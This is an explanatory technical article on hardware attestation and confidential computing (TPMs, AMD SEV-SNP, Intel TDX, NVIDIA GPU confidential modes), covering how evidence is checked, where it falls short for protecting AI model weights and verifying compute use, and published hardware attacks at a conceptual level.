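# Hardware attestation and confidential computing for GPUs: TPMs, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing modes

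## How a computer proves what it is running

Hardware attestation produces signed evidence about a machine's identity, firmware and software that someone can check remotely. Confidential computing shields a program and its data from the owner of the machine that runs it. The two usually come together, because a person renting a machine has little reason to trust a shield that nobody can check from outside. Intel and AMD build both into their server processors, and since the H100 generation NVIDIA has built them into its data-centre GPUs, the chips that train and run many of the largest AI models. Cloud customers use them to keep secrets from the cloud provider. Researchers in AI governance have a different use in mind. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, asks whether evidence from the chip could replace trust in the operator when outsiders want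 to verify limits on AI development.

Suppose a company wants to run a language model it has trained on a GPU server in someone else's data centre. Anyone who copies the file containing the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, has the model. Encryption protects the file on the network and on disk, but the GPU normally needs the weights unencrypted to compute with them, and the owner of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far slower. Before the company sends anything that unlocks the weights, it wants to know whether the processor and GPU are genuine, whether the server has loaded the software the company approved, and whether the server's owner will be able to read the weights.

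NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this case. The weights stay encrypted in transit, and only a virtual machine that has passed attestation gets the key. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting such tools.

### The exchange, step by step

Attestation needs four pieces of standard cryptography. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that finding two inputs with the same output be infeasible for the functions it approves, so the string can serve as a fingerprint of the data. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate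 is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, and a certificate chain is a series of certificates, each signed by the owner of the next, up to a root that the checker already trusts. For a server chip, the root belongs to the manufacturer. A nonce is a random value used only once. The checker sends a new nonce each time and accepts only a signed reply that contains it, so an old reply cannot be reused.

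NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how these fit together for a virtual machine with a GPU attached. Before the virtual machine launches, the company builds and signs its complete image, encrypts the model, and deposits the decryption key with a key-management service, along with a policy on when to release it. The data centre's operator sets up the firmware, switches the GPU into CC mode (which turns on its confidential-computing protections) and launches the virtual machine.

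The launch produces a measurement, which is a hash of a piece of code or configuration recorded before it takes effect. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the process in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The host, meaning the physical server with its hypervisor, operating system and administrators, copies the image into memory and hands it to the protected part of the processor, which hashes it. The host can tamper with the image before the handover, but doing so changes the hash.

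Now the checking service sends a fresh nonce. A small program inside the virtual machine passes it on to the processor and the GPU and collects a signed report from each. In outline, the processor's report contains the measurement M, a description c of the processor's firmware version and security settings, the nonce n, and a public key k that the virtual machine has generated for itself. The processor signs the whole of (M, c, n, k) with a private key that the host's software cannot reach. The checking service accepts the report if

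- the signature is valid under a certificate chain that ends at the manufacturer's root,
- n is the value it sent a moment ago, and
- M and c agree with its reference values, the list of measurements and settings that it counts as good.

The GPU's report, which covers its firmware and settings, goes through similar tests. The key-management service withholds the model key if any firmware is outdated, a security feature is disabled or a certificate has been revoked. If everything passes, the service sends the key over a channel secured with k, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

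Without k, an operator could forward the nonce to an uncompromised machine, collect a valid report there, and have the model key delivered to a different machine. Including k in the signed data creates a binding, a cryptographic tie between the evidence and the machine or connection it is supposed to describe. Real systems have got this binding wrong, and genuine evidence relayed from the wrong machine is one way attestation fails in practice.

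### Who checks and who decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines the vocabulary for attestation in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the entity whose evidence needs checking, here the virtual machine with its processor and GPU. The verifier checks that evidence against reference values. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the example, the relying party is the key-management service, working on the company's behalf. *RFC 9334* includes a use case much like the example, in which a manufacturer ships an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation.

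Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. The passport model is convenient, but results can go out of date, so the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

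Two other roles support the verifier. A reference value provider publishes the measurements that count as good. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably. The lowest layer of the machine, called the root of trust, has no layer beneath it to measure it, so the verifier can rely only on the endorser's assurance that it is sound.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, publishes their reference values, and runs both a verification service and a service that reports revoked certificates. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product from that AI company that uses Intel Trust Authority as its verifier and can run on Intel processors, so Intel may be verifying its own chips. This overlap is a limited concern, because a customer who relies on an Intel root of trust must already trust Intel, but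 it does add an online service that an attacker could compromise.

When a system includes a GPU, the verifier has two signed reports to check, typically from two manufacturers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual pairing of a report from the Intel processor, which covers the virtual machine's software, with an attestation report from the GPU. The GPU's report covers less. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which builds on the IETF's architecture, it lets a relying party verify that the device is an NVIDIA Hopper GPU running in CC mode. The verifier has to infer which AI model the GPU is running, and whether it is training or answering prompts, from the software measured on the processor's side.

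### What the measurement and the nonce leave out

A launch measurement covers what the host loaded at launch. ANSSI notes that the virtual machine can take in more memory afterwards, and no report reflects what that memory contains. The usual remedy is a chain in which each stage of software checks the next before starting it, as in the measured boot of ordinary computers with a TPM, a small security chip. In October 2025 ANSSI judged it impossible to verify the whole chain on any current cloud offering of confidential virtual machines. A typical cloud customer therefore gets less assurance than the exchange described above would provide. The cloud provider supplies the first firmware that the virtual machine runs, and often does not open it to review. Customers who control a bare-metal server can close this gap, but doing so takes some expert engineering.

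The nonce provides freshness, the guarantee that evidence is current and not a replayed old copy. As for timing, it shows only that the chip signed the report after the challenge was sent. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. If a virtual machine is launched in March and challenged in June, its report contains the launch measurement from March with a signature from June, regardless of what its software has done in between.

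### Keeping the owner out

The company still needs to stop the owner from reading the weights, which calls for a trusted execution environment (TEE). The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment that gives some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it or alter the data or code. TEEs rely heavily on encrypted memory. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from the memory chips, using a key that belongs to that one workload, and encrypts it again on the way out, so anyone who reads the memory directly finds ciphertext.

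Intel's SGX, an early design, protected part of a single program, and developers often had to restructure their software to use it. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs as a trusted execution environment (TEE). Ordinary software runs in it without source code changes. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. A GPU starts outside the TEE. In *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models, the virtual machine treats its link to the GPU as untrusted by default and must itself obtain evidence of the GPU's configuration.

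Operating systems ordinarily trust the machine they run on. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a part of the Linux kernel's documentation by Reshetova and Bilbao, adds the host to the list of attackers. The host's software is very large, and a guest that doesn't have to trust it is less exposed to its bugs. The threat model doesn't assume that every cloud provider is malicious. The host still loads the guest's firmware, kernel and start-up options, and all of these are untrusted until attestation has established what they are. The guest does have to trust the processor, its security firmware, the GPU hardware and the manufacturers. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing keys could forge evidence, and the threat model doesn't cover that. It also doesn't cover denial of service, because the host can always switch the machine off.

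Sources agree less about whether confidential computing is meant to protect against physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes basic physical attacks in its scope, such as eavesdropping on the memory bus or plugging a hostile device into a port, and excludes only sophisticated ones, such as probing the chip with an electron microscope. According to ANSSI, the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) among the threats its design does not protect against.

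In the vendors' terms, "the owner cannot read the weights" means that the owner cannot read them through software. This matters a great deal to the company with the weights, because the owner it is worried about has physical access to the server. ANSSI goes further and concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone facing that threat to find a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a place they control, and to treat confidential computing as an extra layer of defence.

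Even a perfect TEE does not stop approved software from leaking data. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal AI assistant in a TEE at Amazon and verifies by attestation that the right program is running. The program sends each prompt to Anthropic's servers, outside the TEE, so the prompts are not private from Anthropic even though nobody has broken the TEE or the attestation. A matching hash shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to find out what it does.

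### Provenance, isolation and accounting

A system can have some of the following three properties without the others, though people tend to assume all three when they hear "attested". Workload provenance is evidence of which code was loaded, on which genuine hardware and in which configuration. Isolation protects a workload's data and code from being read or altered by others on the machine. Resource accounting records how much computation, memory and time the workload used. The company with the weights cares mostly about provenance and isolation. Accounting matters for governance, which may require verifying that nobody is training a new model at all, or that nobody is training one beyond an agreed size.

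Suppose an AI laboratory rents a server with eight GPUs for March, and an inspector later asks how it was used. A signed measurement shows that the server loaded the laboratory's approved program for answering prompts. The measurement would be the same whether the program answered ten prompts or ten million, and if the server's confidential features were off, its owner could have copied the weights while the program ran. Evidence that the GPUs were in CC mode and the memory was sealed would show that the workload was protected, but not whether it was a training run or a chatbot, or whether it ran for an hour or the whole month. A reliable electricity meter showing the GPUs under full load for all 31 days would roughly indicate the amount of computing, but not which heavy program ran or who could read the memory.

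The signed evidence could include usage figures, since the definition in RFC 9334 allows for telemetry, but the attestation reports of today's processors and GPUs do not record how much work was done. Reshetova and Bilbao note that the host controls how much processor time and memory each confidential VM gets. This makes the host best placed to keep such a record, but attestation is meant to remove the need to trust the host's word.

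## The TPM: a signed record of what booted

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small processor that stores keys, computes hashes and signs reports about the computer it belongs to. Manufacturers have shipped TPMs since 2003, and Windows 11 requires one. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, in a tamper-resistant package. A firmware TPM is a program running in a protected part of the main processor, and both Intel and AMD supply one. A virtual TPM is software that imitates the chip for a virtual machine, because the virtual machines on a server cannot safely share one physical TPM. All three accept the same commands, so a verifier needs to find out which kind is replying before deciding how far to trust the replies.

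A TPM receives only the hashes that software on the host sends it. It cannot inspect the computer's memory or monitor what the processor is executing. In measured boot, the host software sends the TPM a hash of each piece of code before that code runs.

### The extend rule

The TPM keeps these hashes in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM computes

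PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The registers used for booting go back to their starting values only when the machine resets.

Take a boot with three steps, firmware, bootloader and kernel, whose hashes are f, b and k. If one register starts at zero and records all of them, it passes through these values:

- P1 = H(0 || f)
- P2 = H(P1 || b)
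- P3 = H(P2 || k)

Suppose an intruder replaces the bootloader with a malicious one whose hash is b′. The second value becomes P2′ = H(P1 || b′), so the final value changes too, even though the kernel is the same. The malicious bootloader can send the TPM any hash in place of k, but to hide the change it would need some x for which H(P2′ || x) equals the old P3. That would require finding two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with a good hash function. The bootloader also cannot misreport its own hash, because the firmware recorded b′ before starting it.

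The order of the measurements matters for the same reason. Recording the bootloader before the firmware gives H(H(0 || b) || f) after two steps, which is not P2. If the TPM added the hashes instead, the order would make no difference.

The root of trust here is the first firmware to run, which takes the first measurement. If it reports a false hash for the code it starts, nothing recorded afterwards can be trusted.

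Real machines spread the record over several registers. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM standard, assigns them in its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) as follows.

| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| PCR 0 | Motherboard firmware and its built-in drivers |
| PCR 1 | Configuration of that firmware |
| PCR 2 | Drivers and other code from add-in cards |
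| PCR 3 | Configuration of that code |
| PCR 4 | Boot manager and operating-system loader |
| PCR 5 | Loader configuration and disk partition table |
| PCR 6 | Reserved for the manufacturer |
| PCR 7 | Secure boot policy |
| PCR 8–15 | Operating system |

With this division, a new network card changes PCR 2 but not PCR 0, so a verifier can require a fixed value for the manufacturer's firmware regardless of which card is installed. The specification places no requirements on the operating system. If the boot manager starts a kernel without recording its hash, the chain of measurements stops there.

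### The quote and its keys

A quote is a signed statement of what the PCRs contain. The page *TPM2 Quote* lists its fields, which include caller-supplied data, where the verifier's nonce goes, and a single hash of the selected PCRs. The quote also gives the TPM's firmware version, a clock reading, and counts of how often the machine has reset and restarted. Unlike the nonce, these counts show whether the machine rebooted between two quotes. If quotes from 1 March and 31 March carry the same counts, the machine did not reboot between those dates.

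The verifier cannot identify the software that booted from a single hash of the registers, so it also needs the event log, an ordered list of every measurement. The host keeps this log in ordinary memory and could edit it, so the verifier replays it by starting from the registers' initial values, applying the extend rule to each entry, and checking the result against the hash in the quote. The check fails if the host has removed or altered a measurement. If it passes, the verifier compares the individual entries with its reference values.

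The Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to skip entries for boot attempts that apparently failed. Malicious code that ran first could have written the later entries itself to hide that it had run.

The signature on a quote comes from an attestation key (AK), which the TPM creates for the purpose. The TPM uses this key to sign only data that it has generated or hashed itself, so the host cannot hand it a made-up quote to sign. The manufacturer vouches for a different key, the endorsement key (EK), which is unique to the TPM and comes with a certificate. Most EKs can decrypt but not sign. The verifier therefore has to establish that the AK is in the same TPM as the EK, and the usual procedure goes like this:

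1. The host sends the verifier the EK's certificate and the public part of the AK, including its description, which states that the private part cannot leave the TPM.
2. The verifier checks the certificate, picks a random secret, and encrypts it to the EK together with the AK's name, a hash of the AK's public part.
3. The TPM decrypts the package, but releases the secret only if it has a key with that name loaded.
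4. The host returns the secret to the verifier.

Only the TPM that holds the EK can recover the secret, and it should do so only if it also holds the AK. In many systems, a certificate authority performs this check once and issues a certificate for the AK, which later verifiers can check directly. The procedure ties the AK to a genuine TPM but not to a particular server. An operator can therefore relay a quote from a machine other than the one the verifier intends to check.

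### Measured boot and secure boot

Secure boot is different from measured boot, despite the similar name. Under secure boot, the firmware checks each program's digital signature and refuses to run any program without a valid one. Under measured boot, the firmware records each program's hash and runs it whatever the hash is. Secure boot therefore protects a machine even when nobody is monitoring it, but it gives an outsider no evidence of what ran. Measured boot provides that evidence, so an outsider can check what ran before deciding whether to send the machine a key.

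If a server's operator starts an old kernel with a well-known security hole, secure boot allows it unless somebody has revoked its signature. The kernel's hash still goes into the log, and a verifier with up-to-date reference values will reject it. An operator who owns the machine may also be able to switch secure boot off or install other signing keys. Either change alters PCR 7, so a verifier that checks both mechanisms will detect it.

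### What a valid quote leaves open

If the TPM is sound and every stage measured the next one correctly, a valid quote and log establish that the machine has loaded the listed components, in the listed order, since its last reset. This provides workload provenance for the boot software but no isolation, because the TPM does not encrypt the machine's memory or restrict who can read it. After the company from the earlier example received a valid quote and sent the weights, an administrator could still copy them out of memory.

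Like a launch measurement, the record doesn't cover later changes to code, such as an intruder rewriting parts of the running kernel in memory. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can narrow this gap by adding hashes of files to the record as the system opens them, but it doesn't detect attacks that change only memory.

Software that matches the reference values can still be unsafe. A kernel with an undiscovered flaw will pass, and so will one with a published flaw if the verifier's reference values are out of date.

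### Weaknesses in TPMs themselves

A discrete TPM is connected to the processor by a bus on the motherboard. Someone with access to the board can listen to the traffic on that bus, or reset the TPM while the processor keeps running and then send the TPM the hashes of a clean boot. TPM 2.0 lets software encrypt sensitive data on the bus, which helps against listening but not against the reset. Opening the chip is harder. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky reported extracting secrets from an Infineon TPM by probing its internal wiring, after six months of work.

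A firmware TPM has no exposed bus, but it is only as secure as the processor's security firmware. *faulTPM* (2023) describes an attack on the firmware TPMs in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 Ryzen processors. The attackers disturbed the processor's supply voltage at the right moment, which let them run their own code in its security processor and recover the secret that protects the TPM's stored data. They could then decrypt anything the TPM had encrypted, whatever conditions its owner had set for access. TPMs normally keep the seed of the endorsement key in the same kind of storage, so such an attacker can probably impersonate the TPM too. The attack requires access to the motherboard, which both a laptop thief and a data centre's owner have.

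A software flaw can affect many manufacturers' TPMs at once because they build on the same reference code. A bug disclosed in 2025 let ordinary programs read data from a TPM or disrupt it. Motherboard makers fixed it on AMD systems with BIOS updates, some of which users cannot roll back, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD partners roll out new BIOS updates to patch TPM vulnerability*.

Two flaws in the reference code, found by Intel researchers and disclosed in August 2026, are more serious for attestation because they undermine the tie between the AK and the EK. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes one that affects every revision of the code up to version 184, from 2025. The TPM reuses a memory slot without clearing it, which lets an attacker make the TPM vouch for a key it does not hold. A certificate authority then certifies the false key,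 and the attacker can sign quotes with any PCR values. The other flaw is that small differences in how long the TPM takes to decrypt let an attacker work out the verifier's secret without a genuine AK.

Both attacks require privileged access to the TPM. This is somewhat reassuring for a company protecting its own laptops from malware, but much less so when the suspect is the server's operator, who already has that access.

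On 12 August, the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) listed AMD and Intel as affected and four organisations as unaffected. It listed the other 31 as unknown, including the chip makers Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* shows that it began releasing corrected firmware to computer makers in May. Most of the processors listed are for desktops, laptops and embedded devices. The only ones from the main EPYC server line are the small 4004 and 4005 series.

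Fixes reach machines slowly because a TPM update usually needs work from both the TPM's maker and the computer's. In the meantime, verifiers can protect themselves. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends a revised protocol that exposes a false key even when the TPM is unpatched. For the timing flaw, it suggests moving from RSA keys to elliptic-curve keys, or setting a time limit. The attack takes about one decryption per bit of padded plaintext. If each decryption takes a tenth of a second, a limit of 100 seconds allows 1,000, fewer than half of the roughly 2,048 required.

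A verifier also wants proof that a TPM has received its update, and a faulty TPM's own report is weak evidence. Since version 184, the standard has offered endorsement keys that change automatically with the TPM's firmware, so a patched TPM has a new key and a new certificate. Older TPMs lack this feature, and some can be returned to old firmware, so the consortium advises checking repeatedly. Version 185, announced in March in the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), adds endorsement and attestation keys designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

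### Virtual TPMs and the cloud provider

In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor manages the virtual TPMs and keeps each one's permanent storage in a file on the host. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that encrypting this file does not by itself stop anyone from tampering with it or replacing it with an older copy. This may be acceptable for an ordinary VM, whose tenant has to trust the host anyway, but a virtual TPM that the host controls is of little use to a confidential VM. Yet a confidential VM often needs one, because AMD's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, not the operating system.

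Eisoldt and colleagues examined where the large cloud providers ran the virtual TPM as of early 2025. Amazon ran it outside the confidential VM, under the hypervisor. They found no documentation of where Google ran it and assumed that it was also outside. Azure ran it inside the confidential VM, in a layer of Microsoft software beneath the tenant's operating system. The report signed by the AMD processor included a hash covering the virtual TPM's attestation key.

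Azure's arrangement protects better against an intruder who takes over the host, but the tenant still had to trust Microsoft, because the layer was closed source and nobody outside Microsoft could work out what its measurement should be. Azure also fetched the AMD report once, at boot, and served a stored copy afterwards, so a verifier could not include its own nonce. Microsoft was developing an open-source replacement for the layer but had not yet deployed it. Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that the tenant had to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip's manufacturer in every offering they studied.

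Researchers have proposed designs that drop this requirement. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) puts the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM, at the most privileged level AMD's hardware provides, where neither the host nor the tenant's operating system can reach it. It creates a new TPM at each start and saves nothing, so there is no file for the host to steal or roll back. However, this also means that a tenant cannot lock a disk key to the TPM and recover it after a restart. *CCxTrust* (2024) criticises the design for not solving this problem, and proposes a separate confidential VM that manages the virtual TPMs' saved state and provides access to the physical TPM.

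### How much of the GPU appears in the log

A GPU on an add-in card may carry an option ROM, a small program that the host's main processor runs during boot. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to widely used open-source firmware, classes this ROM as third-party code, whose measurement goes into PCR 2. Moving the card to another slot can change PCR 2's value even if the code is identical, because the move may change the order of measurement.

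The GPU's driver loads later, with the operating system. If the administrator has set the system up to measure them, the log can include hashes of the driver and any firmware file that the driver uploads to the GPU. These hashes show which files the host opened, but not what the GPU is running.

The host's firmware can also request measurements of the GPU's internal firmware through SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to prove their identity and report measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 specification recommends but does not require this for add-in devices that support it. Such an entry would contain what the GPU reported at boot, so it is only as reliable as the GPU's own root of trust. If somebody updates the card's firmware while the operating system is running, PCR 2 stays out of date until the next boot. A verifier that needs evidence of the GPU's current state has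 to get it from the GPU itself, and NVIDIA gave the H100 its own measured boot and signed report.

The TPM does not record the programs that applications run on a GPU. A running application sends these programs to the driver, often compiling them on the spot, and the driver passes them to the GPU without extending any PCR. The PCR values can therefore be the same whether the GPU has been training a model or sitting idle.

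## AMD SEV-SNP: virtual machines shielded from their host

AMD designed SEV-SNP, the confidential-VM technology in its EPYC server processors, to isolate virtual machines from their host, which a TPM does not do. It also produces a signed report about one virtual machine, whereas a TPM's quote describes how the whole server booted.

AMD developed the technology in three stages, which Singh outlines in *SEV-SNP Overview*. The original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory, and SEV-ES extended the encryption to its processor registers. SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), which arrived with the third generation of EPYC in 2021, added protection against tampering.

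The root of trust is the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small Arm processor on the same chip as the main cores, which runs firmware signed by AMD. In its threat model, AMD trusts the hardware, its microcode, the PSP's firmware and the virtual machine's own image, and treats the hypervisor and the server's BIOS as hostile.

### A key for each virtual machine

The PSP installs each confidential virtual machine's encryption key in the memory controller, the circuit between the processor and its memory chips. The controller selects the key using an identifier attached to every memory access. The hypervisor assigns each virtual machine its identifier but never has the key. Data is unencrypted in the processor's caches, so the hardware keeps each virtual machine's cached data separate. The hypervisor must flush the caches before the PSP lets a new virtual machine reuse an old identifier.

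Encryption alone does not fully protect a virtual machine, because the hypervisor still controls where the machine's memory is stored. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. Each virtual machine has its own page numbers, and the hypervisor maintains a nested page table that maps them to the server's physical pages.

Suppose a confidential VM runs a web server alongside a language model. The VM's page 2 contains a public picture and its page 3 contains some of the model's weights, and the hypervisor has placed them in physical pages 7 and 9, respectively. A hostile hypervisor now edits the nested page table so that the VM's page 2 leads to physical page 9, then asks the web server for the picture. When the web server reads page 2, the memory controller fetches physical page 9 and decrypts it with the VM's own key. The web server then sends out the weights, and the hypervisor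 gets them without breaking the encryption. According to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), Morbitzer and colleagues used remapping to extract a VM's entire memory under an earlier version of SEV.

### The Reverse Map Table

SEV-SNP closes this gap with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each of the server's pages and where in the owner's numbering it belongs. One table covers the whole server. In the example, its entries would look like this:

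| Server's page | Owner | Owner's page number | Validated by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The confidential VM | 2 | Yes |
| 9 | The confidential VM | 3 | Yes |
| 12 | The hypervisor | – | – |

When the web server reads its page 2 and the altered nested page table leads to the server's page 9, the hardware looks up the entry for page 9. That entry contains the number 3, not 2, so the hardware blocks the access.

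The hypervisor could also try to change the entry with the instruction it uses to reassign pages when managing the server's memory. However, AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) states that this instruction can remove a page's validated mark but cannot set it. Only the virtual machine can mark its pages as validated during normal operation. If its operating system validates each page number only once, it will treat a second request for page 2 as an attack.

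The table also stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages and to pages where the PSP keeps records. One of these records, the guest context page, contains the virtual machine's launch measurement and security settings. The PSP encrypts this page, but Schlüter and colleagues found that only the table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it. The table itself is in ordinary memory, and some of its entries protect its own pages.

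By default the hypervisor can still read the ciphertext. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. Schlüter and colleagues list two attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that used visible ciphertext to recover neural networks' weights and users' inputs. In 2023 AMD added an optional feature called ciphertext hiding to its specification. It stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext.

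In the threat table of its white paper, AMD doesn't claim protection against cache side channels or against a hypervisor that tracks which pages a virtual machine uses. It also leaves physical attacks out of scope, including those that use an interposer on the memory bus. An attached GPU can't access the virtual machine's encrypted memory unless the system supports AMD's trusted device input and output.

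### What the launch measurement covers

To start a confidential VM, the hypervisor passes the VM's initial memory to the PSP piece by piece. The PSP encrypts each piece with the VM's key and adds it to a running hash, whose final value is the launch measurement.

The PSP can also place a page of secret keys in the new virtual machine's memory. The PSP and the virtual machine use these keys to exchange encrypted, numbered messages through the hypervisor. The hypervisor can block these messages, but it cannot read them, and it cannot change or replay them undetected. The virtual machine requests its attestation report through this channel.

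The measurement often covers little more than the virtual firmware. To extend it to the Linux kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's start-up options, AMD recommends recent versions of the virtual firmware and of QEMU, the program that launches the virtual machine. This is usually done by including hashes of those files in the measured memory. The virtual firmware then will not start a file that doesn't match its hash.

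The measurement doesn't cover the disk, so the virtual machine has to check the disk itself. A measured kernel can compare the disk with a hash in its start-up options, which are also measured. The tenant can also encrypt the disk and release the key only after attestation, as the company in the earlier example did with its model. The tenant depends on the measured software to control which programs run if they arrive later.

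### Reading the report

A virtual machine can request a report at any time. These are the main fields in AMD's specification:

| Field | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The 48-byte launch measurement | Computed by the PSP at launch |
| Policy | Rules on what the hypervisor may do to the virtual machine | Set by the tenant, fixed at launch |
| Report data | 64 bytes of any content | Supplied by the virtual machine with each request |
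| Host data | 32 bytes of any content | Supplied by the hypervisor at launch |
| Firmware versions | Security version numbers now and at launch, and the version used for the signing key | Recorded by the PSP |
| Platform information | Settings such as whether ciphertext hiding is on | Recorded by the PSP |
| Chip ID | A 64-byte identifier unique to the processor | Read by the PSP, or zeros if the operator hides it |
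| Report ID | An identifier for this virtual machine, the same in all its reports | Generated by the PSP |

A verifier has to check the virtual machine's policy as well as its measurement. One bit of the policy allows debugging, which lets the hypervisor have the PSP decrypt any of the virtual machine's memory. A verifier therefore has to reject any production virtual machine that allows debugging, whatever its measurement. Another bit allows a migration agent, a separate confidential virtual machine that can move this one to another server. The tenant then has to trust the agent too, so the verifier should also check the agent's report.

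The policy can also require ciphertext hiding and set a minimum version for the PSP's interface. It can require the operator to disable RAPL, a feature that measures and limits the processor's power use. Attackers have used power interfaces against earlier versions of SEV. Disabling RAPL protects the tenant, but it also removes one source of evidence about how heavily the processor has been used.

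The virtual machine uses the 64 bytes of report data for the verifier's nonce and the public key that binds the report to a connection. A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the key fit exactly. The PSP does not interpret these bytes, but its signature shows that they came from the virtual machine described in the rest of the report. The signature also covers the host data, but there it shows only what the hypervisor chose to supply.

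A tenant who updates an image often can sign an identity block containing the expected measurement and policy, instead of giving every verifier a new list of measurements. The PSP checks both at launch, and the report then includes a hash of the tenant's key. A verifier can accept any image approved with that key, provided the tenant keeps the key safe.

### Signing keys that depend on the firmware

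The PSP normally signs reports with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from secrets unique to the chip and from the security version numbers of the firmware. On the two older generations, these numbers cover the PSP's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode, and the newest generation adds a fifth component.

Firmware can derive the key for its own version and for older versions, but not for newer ones. A chain of hashes illustrates how this is possible. Suppose each version's secret is the hash of the next version's:

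K₇ = H(K₈), K₆ = H(K₇), and so on.

Someone with K₇ can compute K₆ by hashing it, but computing K₈ would mean reversing the hash function.

Suppose a flaw in version 7 lets attackers steal signing keys, and AMD fixes it in version 8. The attackers can sign whatever they like with a version 7 key, but AMD's certificate ties that key to version 7. Verifiers can reject those signatures by raising their minimum to version 8, so AMD does not have to revoke each chip's certificate separately. This protection fails if verifiers don't raise their minimum, or if the attackers obtain the chip's underlying secret, from which they could derive the keys for every version.

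AMD lets the operator's hypervisor select an older firmware version for signing than the one installed, but never a newer one. This gives customers time to fetch the new certificate. The operator can also install firmware provisionally and go back to the previous version. While firmware is provisional, the PSP will not sign with the new version's key. This prevents an operator from installing a fix, collecting a good report and then returning to the flawed firmware.

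Cloud providers can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives it from the firmware version and a seed reserved for that provider, encrypts it for a particular chip and sends it to the provider to load. A verifier that accepts only a certain provider's VLEK can reject reports from a server that an attacker has bought and tampered with. However, AMD does not use the chip's identity in the derivation, so the provider's servers on the same firmware version share a key. Anyone who extracted it from one of them could sign reports for all of them.

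### When the chip's own connections are hostile

AMD's white paper *AMD SEV-SNP* (2020) cautions that each description of the technology is a goal, not a guarantee. Since 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich have published several attacks that defeat the central goal. One from October 2025, described in SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse*, used the main cores to tamper with the Reverse Map Table while the PSP was still setting it up. The group then targeted the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor to each other and to memory.

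*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the PSP's security checks were built on the false assumption that data the PSP wrote to memory would arrive there. On an ordinary server, the BIOS helps configure the routes through the fabric, and the rest of the machine relies on them. AMD had protected the PSP's firmware, but the BIOS and the hypervisor, which SEV-SNP treats as attackers, could still change parts of the routing configuration that the PSP's writes depended on.

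Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues reported to AMD in August 2025 and published in April 2026, diverted the PSP's writes while the PSP was initialising the Reverse Map Table. The researchers identified two causes. The PSP did not check that the BIOS had locked the routing settings, and the fabric applied its rules for devices to the PSP's traffic before its rules for memory. The PSP did check that the table was in real memory, but it used its own map of the system, which did not reflect the altered routes. Start-up finished normally, and the hypervisor kept control of the table.

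A hypervisor that controls the table can change the guest context page. In one of two attacks that used this, Schlüter and colleagues switched on debugging for a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which gave them access to all its memory. This took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the virtual machine could not detect it. The report that the tenant had checked was correct when the PSP signed it, because debugging was still off.

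They also replaced a malicious virtual machine's measurement with that of a harmless one, and the PSP signed a report containing the false measurement. The signature was genuine and required no stolen key, so a verifier would have found nothing wrong with it.

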